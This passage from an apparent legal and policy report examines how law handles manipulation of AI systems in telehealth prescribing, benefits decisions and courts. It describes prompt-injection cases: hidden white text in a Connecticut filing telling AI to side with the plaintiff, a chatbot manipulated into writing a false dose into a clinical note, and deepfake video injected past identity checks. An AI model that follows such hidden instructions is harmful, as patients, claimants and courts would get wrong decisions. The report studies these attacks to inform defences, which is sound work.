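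But those checks do not cover everything the renewal decision depends on. Pavelle said the system gets medication information from the patient's medical records, while the agreement relies on the photo and Surescripts. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed a blood thinner, but it cannot reliably show that the patient has since started bleeding, so the AI has to ask the patient. A patient could lie, as they could to a telehealth doctor, or could try to talk the model out of referring the case to a physician. Mindgard did not test whether that would work on the renewal system. Doctronic says it does adversarial testing, but its replies to the press gave no results.

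The clinical note belonged to Doctronic's ordinary telehealth service, which the Utah agreement expressly excludes, so the state's safeguards did not cover the part of the business where Mindgard found the flaw. A physician would still have had to approve any prescription, and most would notice a tripled opioid dose. They would be less likely to notice a small change to a less familiar drug, especially if they had only a few minutes to read the note.

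Mindgard's test is good evidence that the public chatbot was easy to manipulate and that the result could reach a physician. Mindgard did not request any prescriptions, so the test does not show that anyone could obtain a dangerous drug through the renewal pilot. About three months into the pilot, a status update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious safety incidents and concluded that the safeguards greatly limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users". This is reassuring about honest patients, but the manipulation risk comes from people who do not behave like typical users.

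### What Utah changed

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board argued that each renewal needs clinical judgement and complained that nobody had consulted it before the launch. It did not mention manipulation. The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal.

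Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed changes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office considered making Doctronic check each patient's full health record or give the patient a video appointment, but decided that Doctronic should only recommend these steps and record why a patient declined. This keeps the service open to people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of adults in Utah according to the memorandum. However, a recommendation is weak protection against manipulation because a patient who is hiding something will decline.

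The proposals for riskier drugs offer better protection. The office wanted to remove flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. For blood thinners, it proposed screening questions before each refill, a physician visit after about 90 days and up-to-date laboratory results on file. The laboratory requirement helps because a blood test is harder for a patient to manipulate than a chatbot.

The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a renewal cost $4, so for most patients the cap would have been $200. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

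By October, Utah had made a similar rule binding on another company, Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments to new patients. Nolla's contract with the state, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), bars the company from using its own terms to limit liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. But the cybersecurity clause is nearly the same as Doctronic's and still focuses on data leaks.

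Nolla's design limits what someone could gain by manipulating its AI. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the AI reads facial photos and structured answers, and can only choose from preapproved treatment plans, none of which include oral drugs. An altered photo would probably get someone the wrong cream. A physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions daily in the next stage, and later checks a weekly sample.

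Another pilot, run by the company Legion, renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. Documents from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy require its AI to agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. This is a sensible test of ordinary performance, but it would not reveal a weakness that appears only when someone manipulates the AI. If one of the first 250 patients manipulated the AI into a wrong decision and it agreed with physicians on the other 249 requests, it would score 99.6% and pass.

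Outside evaluators will also vet new applicants to the programme on clinical and technical grounds, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Those evaluators would be the obvious people to run adversarial tests, which Utah could make a condition of approval.

### When American law treats software as a medical device

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether its AI is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In July 2026, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in Utah's renewal programme.

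Under federal law, a product is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Software that sorts patients by urgency will usually meet this definition. But in 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify for the exclusion, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
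- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance on how it applies these conditions is more lenient than the 2022 version. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. Emergency triage tools will usually remain devices, because a clinician making an urgent decision has little time to review the reasons for a recommendation.

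A system that sorts photographs of moles is a medical device because it analyses images. A triage chatbot for patients is also likely to be one, because it doesn't advise a professional. But a language model that reads a doctor's notes and suggests drugs can fall outside device law if the doctor can see why it suggested them.

None of the four conditions concerns security, so a tool can qualify for the exclusion however easy it is to manipulate. The fourth depends on a professional catching bad advice. That could fail with Doctronic's clinical note, because a physician could read the recommended dose without seeing the invented notice it was based on. A vendor that relies on this exclusion should show the clinician where each claim came from, including any text the patient supplied.

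### What the FDA expects on security

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers any "cyber device", meaning a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. Most AI triage tools sold as devices would qualify.

A company applying to the FDA to sell a cyber device must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale, including a process for outsiders to report them. It must also release updates, list the device's software components and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. A company that closed a report like Mindgard's with automated messages would have trouble showing that its reporting process works.

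Section 524B does not limit the duty to vulnerabilities that let someone break in. The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices lists data poisoning and "model evasion" (its term for adversarial examples) among the threats that makers should address, which is the clearest sign that the agency considers the duty to cover manipulation.

| Document | Status | Relevance to manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Binding law, in force since March 2023 | Requires a plan for vulnerabilities, secure design and updates |
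| Cybersecurity guidance, June 2025 | Final, not binding | Recommends modelling threats and testing security, including with unexpected inputs |
| Decision-support guidance, January 2026 | Final, not binding | Explains which software falls outside device law |
| AI device guidance, January 2025 | Issued as a draft, not binding | Names data poisoning and evasion as threats |

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires adversarial robustness, but that duty does not yet apply to medical devices. In the United States, the only document that directly names adversarial attacks is a draft, and the FDA sets no maximum success rate for them. Lee and colleagues' claim that FDA and European rules lack requirements for adversarial robustness is therefore too strong for Europe, though closer to the truth for the United States.

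Device law also has a reporting duty that does not depend on a security breach. A manufacturer must normally tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Hospitals have a similar duty with a shorter deadline. If hidden text led a triage device to send a heart attack patient home, the injury would trigger the reporting duty even if nobody had entered the system without permission.

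### How a medical tool escapes these rules

Section 524B doesn't cover every device. Its duties apply when a maker submits an application to the FDA, so a low-risk device that doesn't need an application is exempt. A device that the FDA cleared before March 2023 is also exempt, unless the maker changes it enough to need a new application. The FDA chooses not to enforce device rules against many low-risk health apps.

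General-purpose chatbots avoid medical device regulation more easily. A chatbot is not normally a device if its maker does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment, even though millions of people may ask it about chest pain. A company whose product comes close to those uses can describe it as health information to argue that it is not a device. The FDA considers marketing as well as disclaimers, so this argument is weaker for a chatbot sold as an "AI doctor".

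Doctronic's renewal system doesn't fit the decision-support exclusion well because, in the final phase of the pilot, it will send most renewals to the pharmacy without a professional's approval. There is a strong argument that it is a device, but this matters little while the FDA doesn't regulate it. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) argued that the FDA should set the rules rather than a state commerce department. This seems right for security testing, because the FDA already has staff who review applications for cybersecurity. But moving responsibility to the FDA would not help patients in Utah unless the FDA used its powers.

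### Health privacy law

The HIPAA Security Rule applies to most American healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. It requires them to assess the risks to electronic health information and to protect its confidentiality, integrity and availability against threats they can reasonably anticipate. Prompt injection is now one of those threats for a provider that lets a language model write clinical notes.

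Under the rule, data has integrity if nobody has altered or destroyed it without authorisation. A manipulated chatbot that changes the dose in an existing record clearly compromises that record's integrity. If the chatbot writes a new note that is wrong from the start, the provider can argue, as an employer can under the GDPR, that there was no accurate record to alter. The rule's definition of a "security incident" is more helpful, because it includes unauthorised interference with the operation of an information system.

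The duty to notify patients is narrower. It applies when someone acquires, accesses, uses or discloses health information in a way the privacy rules do not allow. A false dose in a patient's own note will not usually meet this test, so HIPAA may require a clinic to guard against the manipulation but not to tell the patient about it. Patients also cannot sue under HIPAA. The law may not cover a chatbot company that is not a healthcare provider and does not work for one.

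### European device rules

The EU regulates more medical software as devices than the United States does, because its Medical Device Regulation generally requires an independent assessment even if a doctor can review the software's reasoning. A decision-support tool that is exempt from FDA device regulation may therefore still need a certificate in the EU.

The regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including for information security. They must also specify minimum IT security measures for the customer's setting, including protection against unauthorised access. MDCG 2019-16, a non-binding guidance document from European device authorities, explained these duties in 2019. It treats security weaknesses as possible safety risks, which is a useful approach to manipulation, but it predates medical chatbots and concentrates on conventional attacks.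 Further guidance from June 2025, also non-binding, explains how the device rules fit with the AI Act.

As in the United States, manufacturers must report serious harm whether or not anyone broke into the system. They normally have 15 days after learning of the incident, and less time for deaths and serious threats to public health.

A hospital that builds a triage tool for its own patients is exempt from most of the regulation if it meets certain conditions, such as showing that no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. The tool must still meet the general safety requirements, including those on information security. But no independent body has to check the tool, so the hospital's own staff may be the only people who could find out how easy it is to manipulate.

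### A clinician who relies on manipulated advice

Suppose a physician reads an AI-generated note with a false dose, prescribes that dose and injures the patient. In an American malpractice case, the court will ask whether the physician acted as a reasonably careful physician would have. The AI's recommendation does not replace that standard. If the dose was three times the usual amount of a familiar drug, the physician should have noticed, and manipulation of the software will probably be a weak defence.

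The physician has a better defence if the manipulation was hard to see. The note might list a normal result for a kidney test that was never done. Whether the physician was careless then depends on how easily they could have checked. A hospital doctor with the results on another screen has less excuse than a telehealth doctor with no access to them. English courts reach a similar result by asking whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did.

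The FDA's decision-support exclusion can increase the physician's liability risk. To qualify for it, a vendor designs its tool so that a physician can review each recommendation independently. If a patient sues over a wrong recommendation, the vendor can point to this design and argue that the physician should have caught the error.

Utah regulators agreed not to discipline a provider who is merely the named prescriber for Doctronic's AI renewals and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This protection would probably not cover a physician who reviews a renewal and wrongly approves it. It also does not stop a patient from suing a physician over a renewal the physician never saw.

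The patient may also be able to sue the hospital, which may owe a duty of care that it cannot delegate. In some places, the patient can also sue the maker of a defective product for injury without proving fault. The most useful evidence for the physician will be a copy of the note as it appeared at the time, because the vendor may later correct the record or update the model that wrote it.

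## Public benefits decisions

A person who wrongly loses a disability benefit can't apply to another agency, as a refused borrower can apply to another lender, and may miss the rent before anyone corrects the mistake.

### Two opposite errors

A manipulated system can pay a fraudster, or it can refuse or suspend a genuine claimant's benefits. A single fraud can cause both errors. Suppose a thief claims unemployment benefit in a nurse's name and uses a faked video of her face to pass the identity check. The agency pays the thief. When the nurse loses her job a few months later, the system finds the open claim in her name and treats her own application as the suspicious one.

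Defences can also hurt genuine claimants. An agency that has just lost money to fraud will probably tighten its checks, and honest people with a poor phone camera or a worn passport may then fail them.

There is no well-known court decision about a benefits claim in which someone manipulated an AI system through its inputs, and no well-known field count of such claims like Zhang and colleagues' count for CVs. The available evidence concerns identity fraud, where software often checks identities, and benefits software that failed without being manipulated.

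### Why fraudsters attack the identity check

An agency can check a claimant's stated past earnings against tax or employer records. A thief who uses a real person's identity does not need to manipulate that check, because the victim's work history is genuine. The thief lies mainly about who is applying, and one who finds a way past the identity check can reuse it with thousands of stolen names.

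American unemployment insurance showed how expensive this can be. Congress created temporary programmes during the COVID-19 pandemic, and states had to pay huge numbers of new claimants quickly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, estimated in *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) that fraud cost between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11–15% of all unemployment benefits paid. It examined a sample of payments, matched them against federal databases and projected the results. The Department of Labor objected that the estimate was probably too high, but GAO stood by it.

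By March 2023, states had identified only $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments and recovered $1.2 billion, about 1% of GAO's estimate. Agencies therefore cannot count on recovering the money from fraudsters.

GAO's figure covers every kind of unemployment fraud, including simple lies and stolen personal details, so it does not measure how often people deceived an AI system. Most of the fraud also happened before convincing fake video was cheap to make.

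### What NIST requires against forged images and video

In July 2025, NIST published SP 800-63-4, a new edition of its rules for checking identity online. The volume on enrolling new users, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), covers forged and injected media. In an injection attack of this kind, the attacker inserts a fake image or video between the camera and the software that checks it. This differs from prompt injection, in which the attacker supplies an instruction.

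The company or agency that checks identities must look for signs that the picture did not come from a real camera, such as software that imitates one. It must also analyse all submitted media for tampering, test its automated detectors against available forgeries, and record how many they miss. An agency that relies on the service can ask for those results. Staff who check someone by video must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the person to move an object in front of their face.

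Other measures are only recommendations. The checker should look for traces of known deepfake tools, confirm that the device's camera is genuine, and have people review some automated decisions. It should also hire independent testers to attack its fraud controls from time to time.

Unlike the draft European standard for AI security, the guidelines set some numerical limits:

| Problem | Limit in testing |
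|---|---|
| Someone poses as another person in front of the camera, for example with a mask | Fewer than 7% of attempts succeed |
| Forged identity document | No more than 10% accepted |
| Genuine identity document | No more than 10% rejected |
| Injected image or video | None |

These limits are generous. If 100,000 people apply and 2,000 of their documents are forged, a checker that barely met both document limits would accept 200 forgeries and reject 9,800 genuine documents. About 84% of the rejected applicants would be honest. Most of the 200 forgers should fail later, when the system compares their faces with the documents, but the rejected honest applicants need a way to resume their applications.

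NIST therefore requires an easy-to-find, easy-to-use procedure for people who fail a fraud check. The checker should also offer help from a trained person who can assess the case. After a successful check, the checker must notify the applicant at a confirmed postal address or phone number and explain how to dispute the result. A confirmed email address is enough at the lowest level of assurance. In the earlier example, this notice might reach the nurse before she loses her job, unless the thief has substituted another address.

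The guidelines do not cover every way to manipulate a benefits claim. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* lists seven threats, including deepfake video and bots that file benefits claims with stolen data, but not text hidden in a document to influence a language model. NIST wrote the guidelines for federal online services, so states, which run unemployment insurance, have to follow them only if a law, grant or contract requires it.

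### What M-25-21 requires of federal agencies

OMB's Memorandum M-25-22 and the GSA clause govern what federal agencies buy, while M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), governs how they use AI, including systems they build themselves. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to important services.

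Most benefits uses qualify. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for:

- deciding applications for critical federal benefits, or affecting people's ability to apply
- deciding whether someone remains eligible
- controlling access to online benefits services, for example through face recognition
- detecting fraud against government services
- deciding penalties related to benefits

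Including fraud detection is useful because a false fraud flag can stop a payment as effectively as a refusal. A system is still high-impact if a person approves the final decision. An agency can still decide that a particular use is not high-impact, but an official must give written reasons and the agency must publish a summary.

Before using a high-impact system, the agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the vendor will not reveal the model or code, the agency can submit test cases and examine the outputs. The agency must also write an impact assessment, have it reviewed by someone who did not help develop the system, and get a named person to accept the risk in writing. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor its performance and security. People affected must have access to timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal.

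M-25-21 lists "adversarial evasion or manipulation of AI" among the factors that can create risk, and gives the example of someone deliberately causing a system to misclassify an input. But its testing requirement does not mention adversarial inputs, so an agency could test a claims model on thousands of applications, all of them honest, and plausibly say that it had complied. The better reading is that such a test is incomplete, because fraud is part of the real world for any benefits programme. OMB could settle the matter by adding adversarial tests to the minimum practices.

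Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they had implemented these practices, and they must safely stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. That officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

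The memo does not bind the states that run unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, however complicated those rules are. Claimants cannot sue to enforce the memo, because OMB says it creates no rights for the public.

### Whether agencies complied

After the deadline, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance details for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and had withdrawn or retired four others. The Department of Labor said it had no non-compliant uses. It had classified only one system as high-impact, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

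Other agencies disclosed less. The State Department listed no appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicaid, had not published an updated inventory of its AI systems, and neither had the departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation and Homeland Security. FedScoop did not report on the Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits to tens of millions of people.

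FedScoop found almost no waivers. One of the few was for a Department of Energy document search tool that the department did not class as high-impact. The small number of waivers does not by itself show compliance, because an agency that reclassifies a system no longer needs one. The Department of Energy had reclassified two systems and the Environmental Protection Agency one. None of the three systems decided benefits, but a benefits agency could also reclassify its systems.

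The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has warned that agencies with few resources, including some whose tools most affect people on low incomes, may struggle to put safeguards in place. Those agencies are also the least likely to have staff who can design a convincing attack to test their own system.

### What a wrongly refused claimant can demand

The US Constitution prevents a state from taking away someone's benefits without due process, which usually means adequate notice and a fair hearing. Courts decide how much process is due by weighing the claimant's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and the value of extra safeguards against the government's interest, including cost. The test does not depend on why the system made a mistake, so a claimant whose benefits stopped because of manipulation should be able to use it without proving who manipulated the system.

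The leading cases concern systems that were faulty rather than manipulated. In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), federal judge B. Lynn Winmill considered software that Idaho used to set care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. The state built the tool from only 733 of the 3,512 records it started with, mainly because many of the others contained errors or gaps. The state's own staff estimated that the tool gave 10–15% of participants too little money.

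Idaho had once let participants ask a person to reconsider their budgets, but it had abolished these reviews by the time of the ruling. 62% of the reviews led to an increase. People with obviously low budgets were probably more likely to ask, so this does not mean that 62% of all budgets were wrong, but it does show how much human review can correct.

Winmill ordered the state to write clear standards for appeals, explain its refusals and ensure each participant had a suitable person to help them. The state also had to let participants use the scoring booklet behind their assessments as evidence. The booklet's publisher had objected that secrecy prevented "teaching to the test", which is an argument about manipulation. Winmill accepted that disclosure could do some harm, but decided the risk of uncorrected errors mattered more. He suggested disclosing only the necessary pages and restricting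 how people could use them.

The same compromise would work for an AI system. A claimant needs to know what information the system used and how it affected the decision, but not which phrases its filter catches. But an agency cannot keep everything secret. ACLU of Idaho reports that when the state considered another assessment tool, a magistrate judge refused to let it withhold the manual throughout the process, including appeals.

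The second case, *A.M.C. v. Smith* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, 2024), concerned TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme. Its eligibility software, launched in 2019, had programming errors and design defects that made it overlook some categories under which people could qualify. TennCare still sent people notices saying it had considered every category. The court found violations of due process, the Medicaid Act and disability law, and said that people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get healthcare they are entitled to.

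TennCare had also refused hearings to people who did not raise what it called a "valid factual dispute", and the court held that this policy was unlawful. This holding could be especially valuable when someone has manipulated a system's inputs, because a claimant who has never seen the forged document or planted web page cannot say which fact the system got wrong.

According to the National Health Law Program's *AMC Case Explainer* (2024), written by lawyers for the plaintiffs, the consulting firm Deloitte operated the software, but the court said TennCare "cannot divorce itself" from it. An agency that blamed a vendor for a model that anyone could manipulate could expect the same answer.

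Winning such a case does not guarantee that the problem will be fixed quickly. *Memorandum Decision and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2025) records that the court approved a settlement in January 2017 requiring a new budget tool. In November 2025, ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* still described the state as having no fair replacement, although the court had appointed a special master (an outside expert who helps carry out its orders) in 2024. In Tennessee, the court ordered mediation over the remedy after its ruling, according to the Tennessee Justice Center.

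### Why claimants rarely get damages

A claimant who wins an ordinary benefits appeal can often recover the missed payments. It is much harder to get compensation for harm caused by the delay, such as an eviction while the appeal was pending, because the law protects governments from many damages claims.

Sovereign immunity generally prevents a federal court from ordering a state to pay damages or past benefits from state funds, but the court can order state officials to follow federal law in the future. The TennCare plaintiffs therefore asked for reinstatement and better procedures rather than damages. They also asked for a notice telling former members how to seek past benefits through the state's own process.

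People can sue state officials personally, but qualified immunity protects an official who did not violate a clearly established right. The right to notice and a hearing is clearly established. An official who merely failed to order a test of the agency's software against hidden text would have a strong defence, because there is no clearly established right to such a test.

The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence claims against the federal government, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement. A claimant could argue that M-25-21 removed the agency's choice by requiring tests. The agency would reply that it could still choose which tests to run, and would probably succeed if it had run some. In 1988, the Supreme Court also ruled that people whose disability benefits had been wrongly stopped could not sue the responsible officials for damages under the Constitution, because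 Congress had already provided an appeals system.

State law sometimes offers more. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud through its automated unemployment system. The state's supreme court ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages under the Michigan constitution, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. Nobody had manipulated that system either, but the case is a useful precedent for genuine claimants who lose benefits because a fraud filter wrongly flags them.

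Vendors do not automatically share the government's immunity. A federal contractor can often avoid liability for doing what the government lawfully told it to do. A related defence protects a contractor from liability for a product's design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew about that the government did not. The Supreme Court created this defence for military equipment, and courts disagree about how far it extends.

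A vendor would have trouble using the government contractor defense for a benefits tool that follows instructions hidden in its inputs. Few agencies specify how a model should treat such instructions, so there may be no approved design to rely on. A vendor that knew of a successful attack and did not tell the agency would also fail the defense's disclosure requirement. Even if the defense failed, the claimant would still have to show that the vendor was liable under ordinary tort law.

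### The position in Europe and the UK

Benefits systems appear in Annex III of the EU AI Act, so their vendors will have to meet the Act's security duty. Until that duty applies, claimants in the EU depend mainly on national appeals and on compensation claims under the GDPR, like the one that followed the hack of Bulgaria's tax agency.

The Dutch government refused to publish the risk model behind SyRI, a system for detecting benefits fraud, partly because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the use of SyRI, holding that the law behind it violated the right to private life and was not transparent enough. As in Idaho, the risk that people would game the system did not justify preventing them from checking how it had assessed them.

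In the UK, a claimant can normally ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider a decision and then appeal to an independent tribunal. Courts can also review the system itself. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for four working mothers whose payments varied sharply because the Universal Credit software sometimes counted two months' wages in one period. It held that the DWP had acted irrationally by not correcting this known design problem, which did not involve manipulation.

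British claimants have little chance of winning damages for ordinary carelessness in a benefits decision. In the late 1980s the Court of Appeal held that an official deciding an unemployment claim owed the claimant no duty of care, largely because the law already provided a right of appeal. The Department for Work and Pensions can make discretionary payments for maladministration, and data protection law may allow compensation if it mishandled personal data.

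## When the manipulator is held responsible

Security, product and sectoral rules mostly bind the organisations that sell or use AI systems. Other laws apply to people who manipulate those systems, and in August 2026 an American court punished someone for trying to manipulate one.

### The Connecticut sanction

The plaintiff in *Elliot v. New York Bariatric Group* was suing a medical company in the Connecticut Superior Court without a lawyer. In July 2026 the plaintiff filed documents with tiny white text telling any AI model that read them to agree with the filing. Ifrah Law's *In the Age of AI, Litigators Must Read Between the Lines, Literally* says this is apparently the first confirmed prompt injection aimed at an American court. The court discovered the hidden text because someone noticed odd white space on the page, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing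 Telling AI to Side With Them*.

Judge Walter Spader ordered the plaintiff to explain the hidden instructions and warned against hiding text. The plaintiff hid more text anyway, including on the morning of the hearing, though the later messages were jokes. The plaintiff called the original instructions an "audit" to find out whether the court used AI, but Spader did not believe this. The explanation is also weak because an audit needs only a harmless marker that shows whether a machine has read the page, and these instructions asked the machine to take the plaintiff's side.

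*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the order of 6 August at length. Connecticut had recently adopted a court rule that requires people to check what an AI tool produces, but the rule does not cover someone who corrupts what the tool reads. Spader therefore relied on the duty of candour (honesty towards the court) and on the court's inherent power to protect its proceedings. He compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge, which the other side cannot see or answer. He also treated the hiding as evidence of a bad purpose, because the plaintiff could have addressed the AI in visible text.

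The plaintiff lost the right to file electronically and must now file on paper, but the case continues. Spader called this the narrowest measure that would reliably address the conduct. The plaintiff told 404 Media that clerks scan paper filings, so faint text could still reach a machine. That may be true of light grey text, but white text disappears when printed.

Nobody showed that the hidden text affected any AI system. Spader wrote that the text "had no impact on a ruling" because the court does not use AI to review filings, and that the attempt itself was the misconduct. When 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, the output was a ruling against the plaintiff and a statement that the model had detected the hidden instructions and ignored them.

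The decision comes from a trial court and does not bind other courts. It also depends on a duty that people owe to courts. A benefits claimant who hides text in papers for an appeal hearing is in a similar position, but a job applicant owes an employer no such duty, so an employer has to rely on computer crime or fraud law.

### Whether an open form gives authorisation

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main American law against hacking. Its best-known offence is accessing a computer "without authorization", or exceeding authorised access, and so obtaining information. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant searched a licence plate database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reasons. Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either may or may not enter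 a particular part of a computer system.

An employer that puts an upload form on the open internet has authorized everyone to access it. An applicant who uploads a CV with hidden text enters only the part of the system meant for CVs, and usually obtains nothing except a decision. The applicant's bad motive does not make that access unauthorized.

The employer could ban hidden text in its terms of use, but breaking that ban may not violate the CFAA. The Supreme Court left open whether a contract or policy can make access unauthorized under the Act. In a 2020 case about academics who planned to give false information to employment websites to test them for discrimination, a federal court in Washington, D.C., held that breaking a consumer website's terms was not in itself a crime under the CFAA.

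One of prosecutors' two better arguments is that the CFAA defines exceeding authorised access to include altering information the person is not entitled to alter, which could cover a changed score. The defence would reply that the score was wrong from the start and nobody altered it, as an employer might also argue under the GDPR.

The second argument relies on a separate offence that does not require access. A person commits it by knowingly transmitting "information, code, or command" and so intentionally causing damage without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of a system or its information. An instruction hidden in a CV is a command in the ordinary sense, and the employer never authorised applicants to impair its scoring. This offence fits prompt injection better than the access offence does. But *Van Buren* associated damage with technological harms such as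 corrupted files, and a screener that follows one applicant's hidden instruction still works normally for the next applicant.

### Amazon v. Perplexity and planted web pages

A recent appeal ruling makes it harder to use the access offence against someone who plants text for an AI system to find. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser with an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site, then sued, and in March 2026 won a preliminary injunction (a temporary order made before trial). The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026).

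The Ninth Circuit held that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers, because the user had done so with the agent as a tool. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's machine and sent back instructions, but never communicated directly with Amazon's servers. JOLT Digest points out that the lower court had focused on authorisation, while the Ninth Circuit decided the appeal on access. It therefore did not rule on whether Amazon's refusal had made the agent's visits unauthorised.

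Someone who publishes a web page to bias a lender's model against a borrower never contacts the lender's computers, because the lender's own system fetches the page. If Perplexity's sending instructions to an agent that was using Amazon's site did not count as accessing Amazon, the publisher has a good argument that putting text on a website is not access either.

The comparison is imperfect because Perplexity's users wanted the agent's help, while the lender does not want instructions from a stranger. Smith also left open whether a company could control an agent in a way that meant the company itself gained entry. A prosecutor could argue that a successful injection gives the manipulator that kind of control. The applicant who uploads a CV has a weaker argument on access than the publisher does, because the applicant's browser sends the file directly to the employer's server.

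The Ninth Circuit also stressed that courts must read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and repeated earlier warnings against criminalising everyday computer use. Both points would help an applicant who had hidden a list of genuine skills in a CV. California's computer crime law defines access more broadly and includes causing input to a computer's processing functions, which describes uploading a CV well. The applicant could still argue that the employer had permitted the upload.

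### OpenEvidence v. Pathway

One lawsuit might have produced a ruling on prompt injection itself. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs an AI medical information service, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had entered the service with stolen credentials and used dozens of prompt injections to extract trade secrets. Pathway argued, among other things, that the CFAA does not apply to public websites.

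Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, then bought Pathway. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October 2025 and said it would pursue the allegations in its suit against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Doximity's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual accounts, records that OpenEvidence gave up the trade secrets claim in that suit, and that in January 2026 the judge allowed the CFAA and contract claims to continue. Like the early rulings against Workday, the January ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true, and Doximity denied them.

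*OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported on 20 October that the two companies had settled. They asked the court to dismiss every claim permanently while they were still exchanging evidence (何, 2026, *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*), so no court decided whether the alleged injections broke the CFAA.

A ruling for OpenEvidence might not have helped an employer much. OpenEvidence alleged that its rivals had posed as doctors to gain access and had taken information out, whereas an applicant who uploads a CV under their own name isn't impersonating anyone or taking information.

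### The UK's offence of unauthorised acts

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits manipulation through inputs better, because section 3 covers any unauthorised act in relation to a computer, not just the unauthorised access covered by section 1. An act is unauthorised if the person responsible for the computer has not consented to it. The offender must know the act is unauthorised and must intend to impair, or be reckless about impairing, the operation of a computer or program or the reliability of data. The maximum sentence under section 3 is ten years.

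*DPP v Lennon* concerned a teenager who had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The magistrates' court judge reasoned that the company had consented to each one because it had an email server in order to receive emails. In 2006 the High Court disagreed, holding that the owner of such a system consents to ordinary emails but not to emails sent to disrupt it.

An employer similarly consents to receive CVs, but probably not commands for its model. An applicant who hides a command in a CV wants the model to stop scoring normally, which looks like an intention to impair the program. Hidden keywords are a harder case because the program still looks for skills in text, as the employer intended when buying it, and the applicant may say that every word is true.

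### False statements in applications

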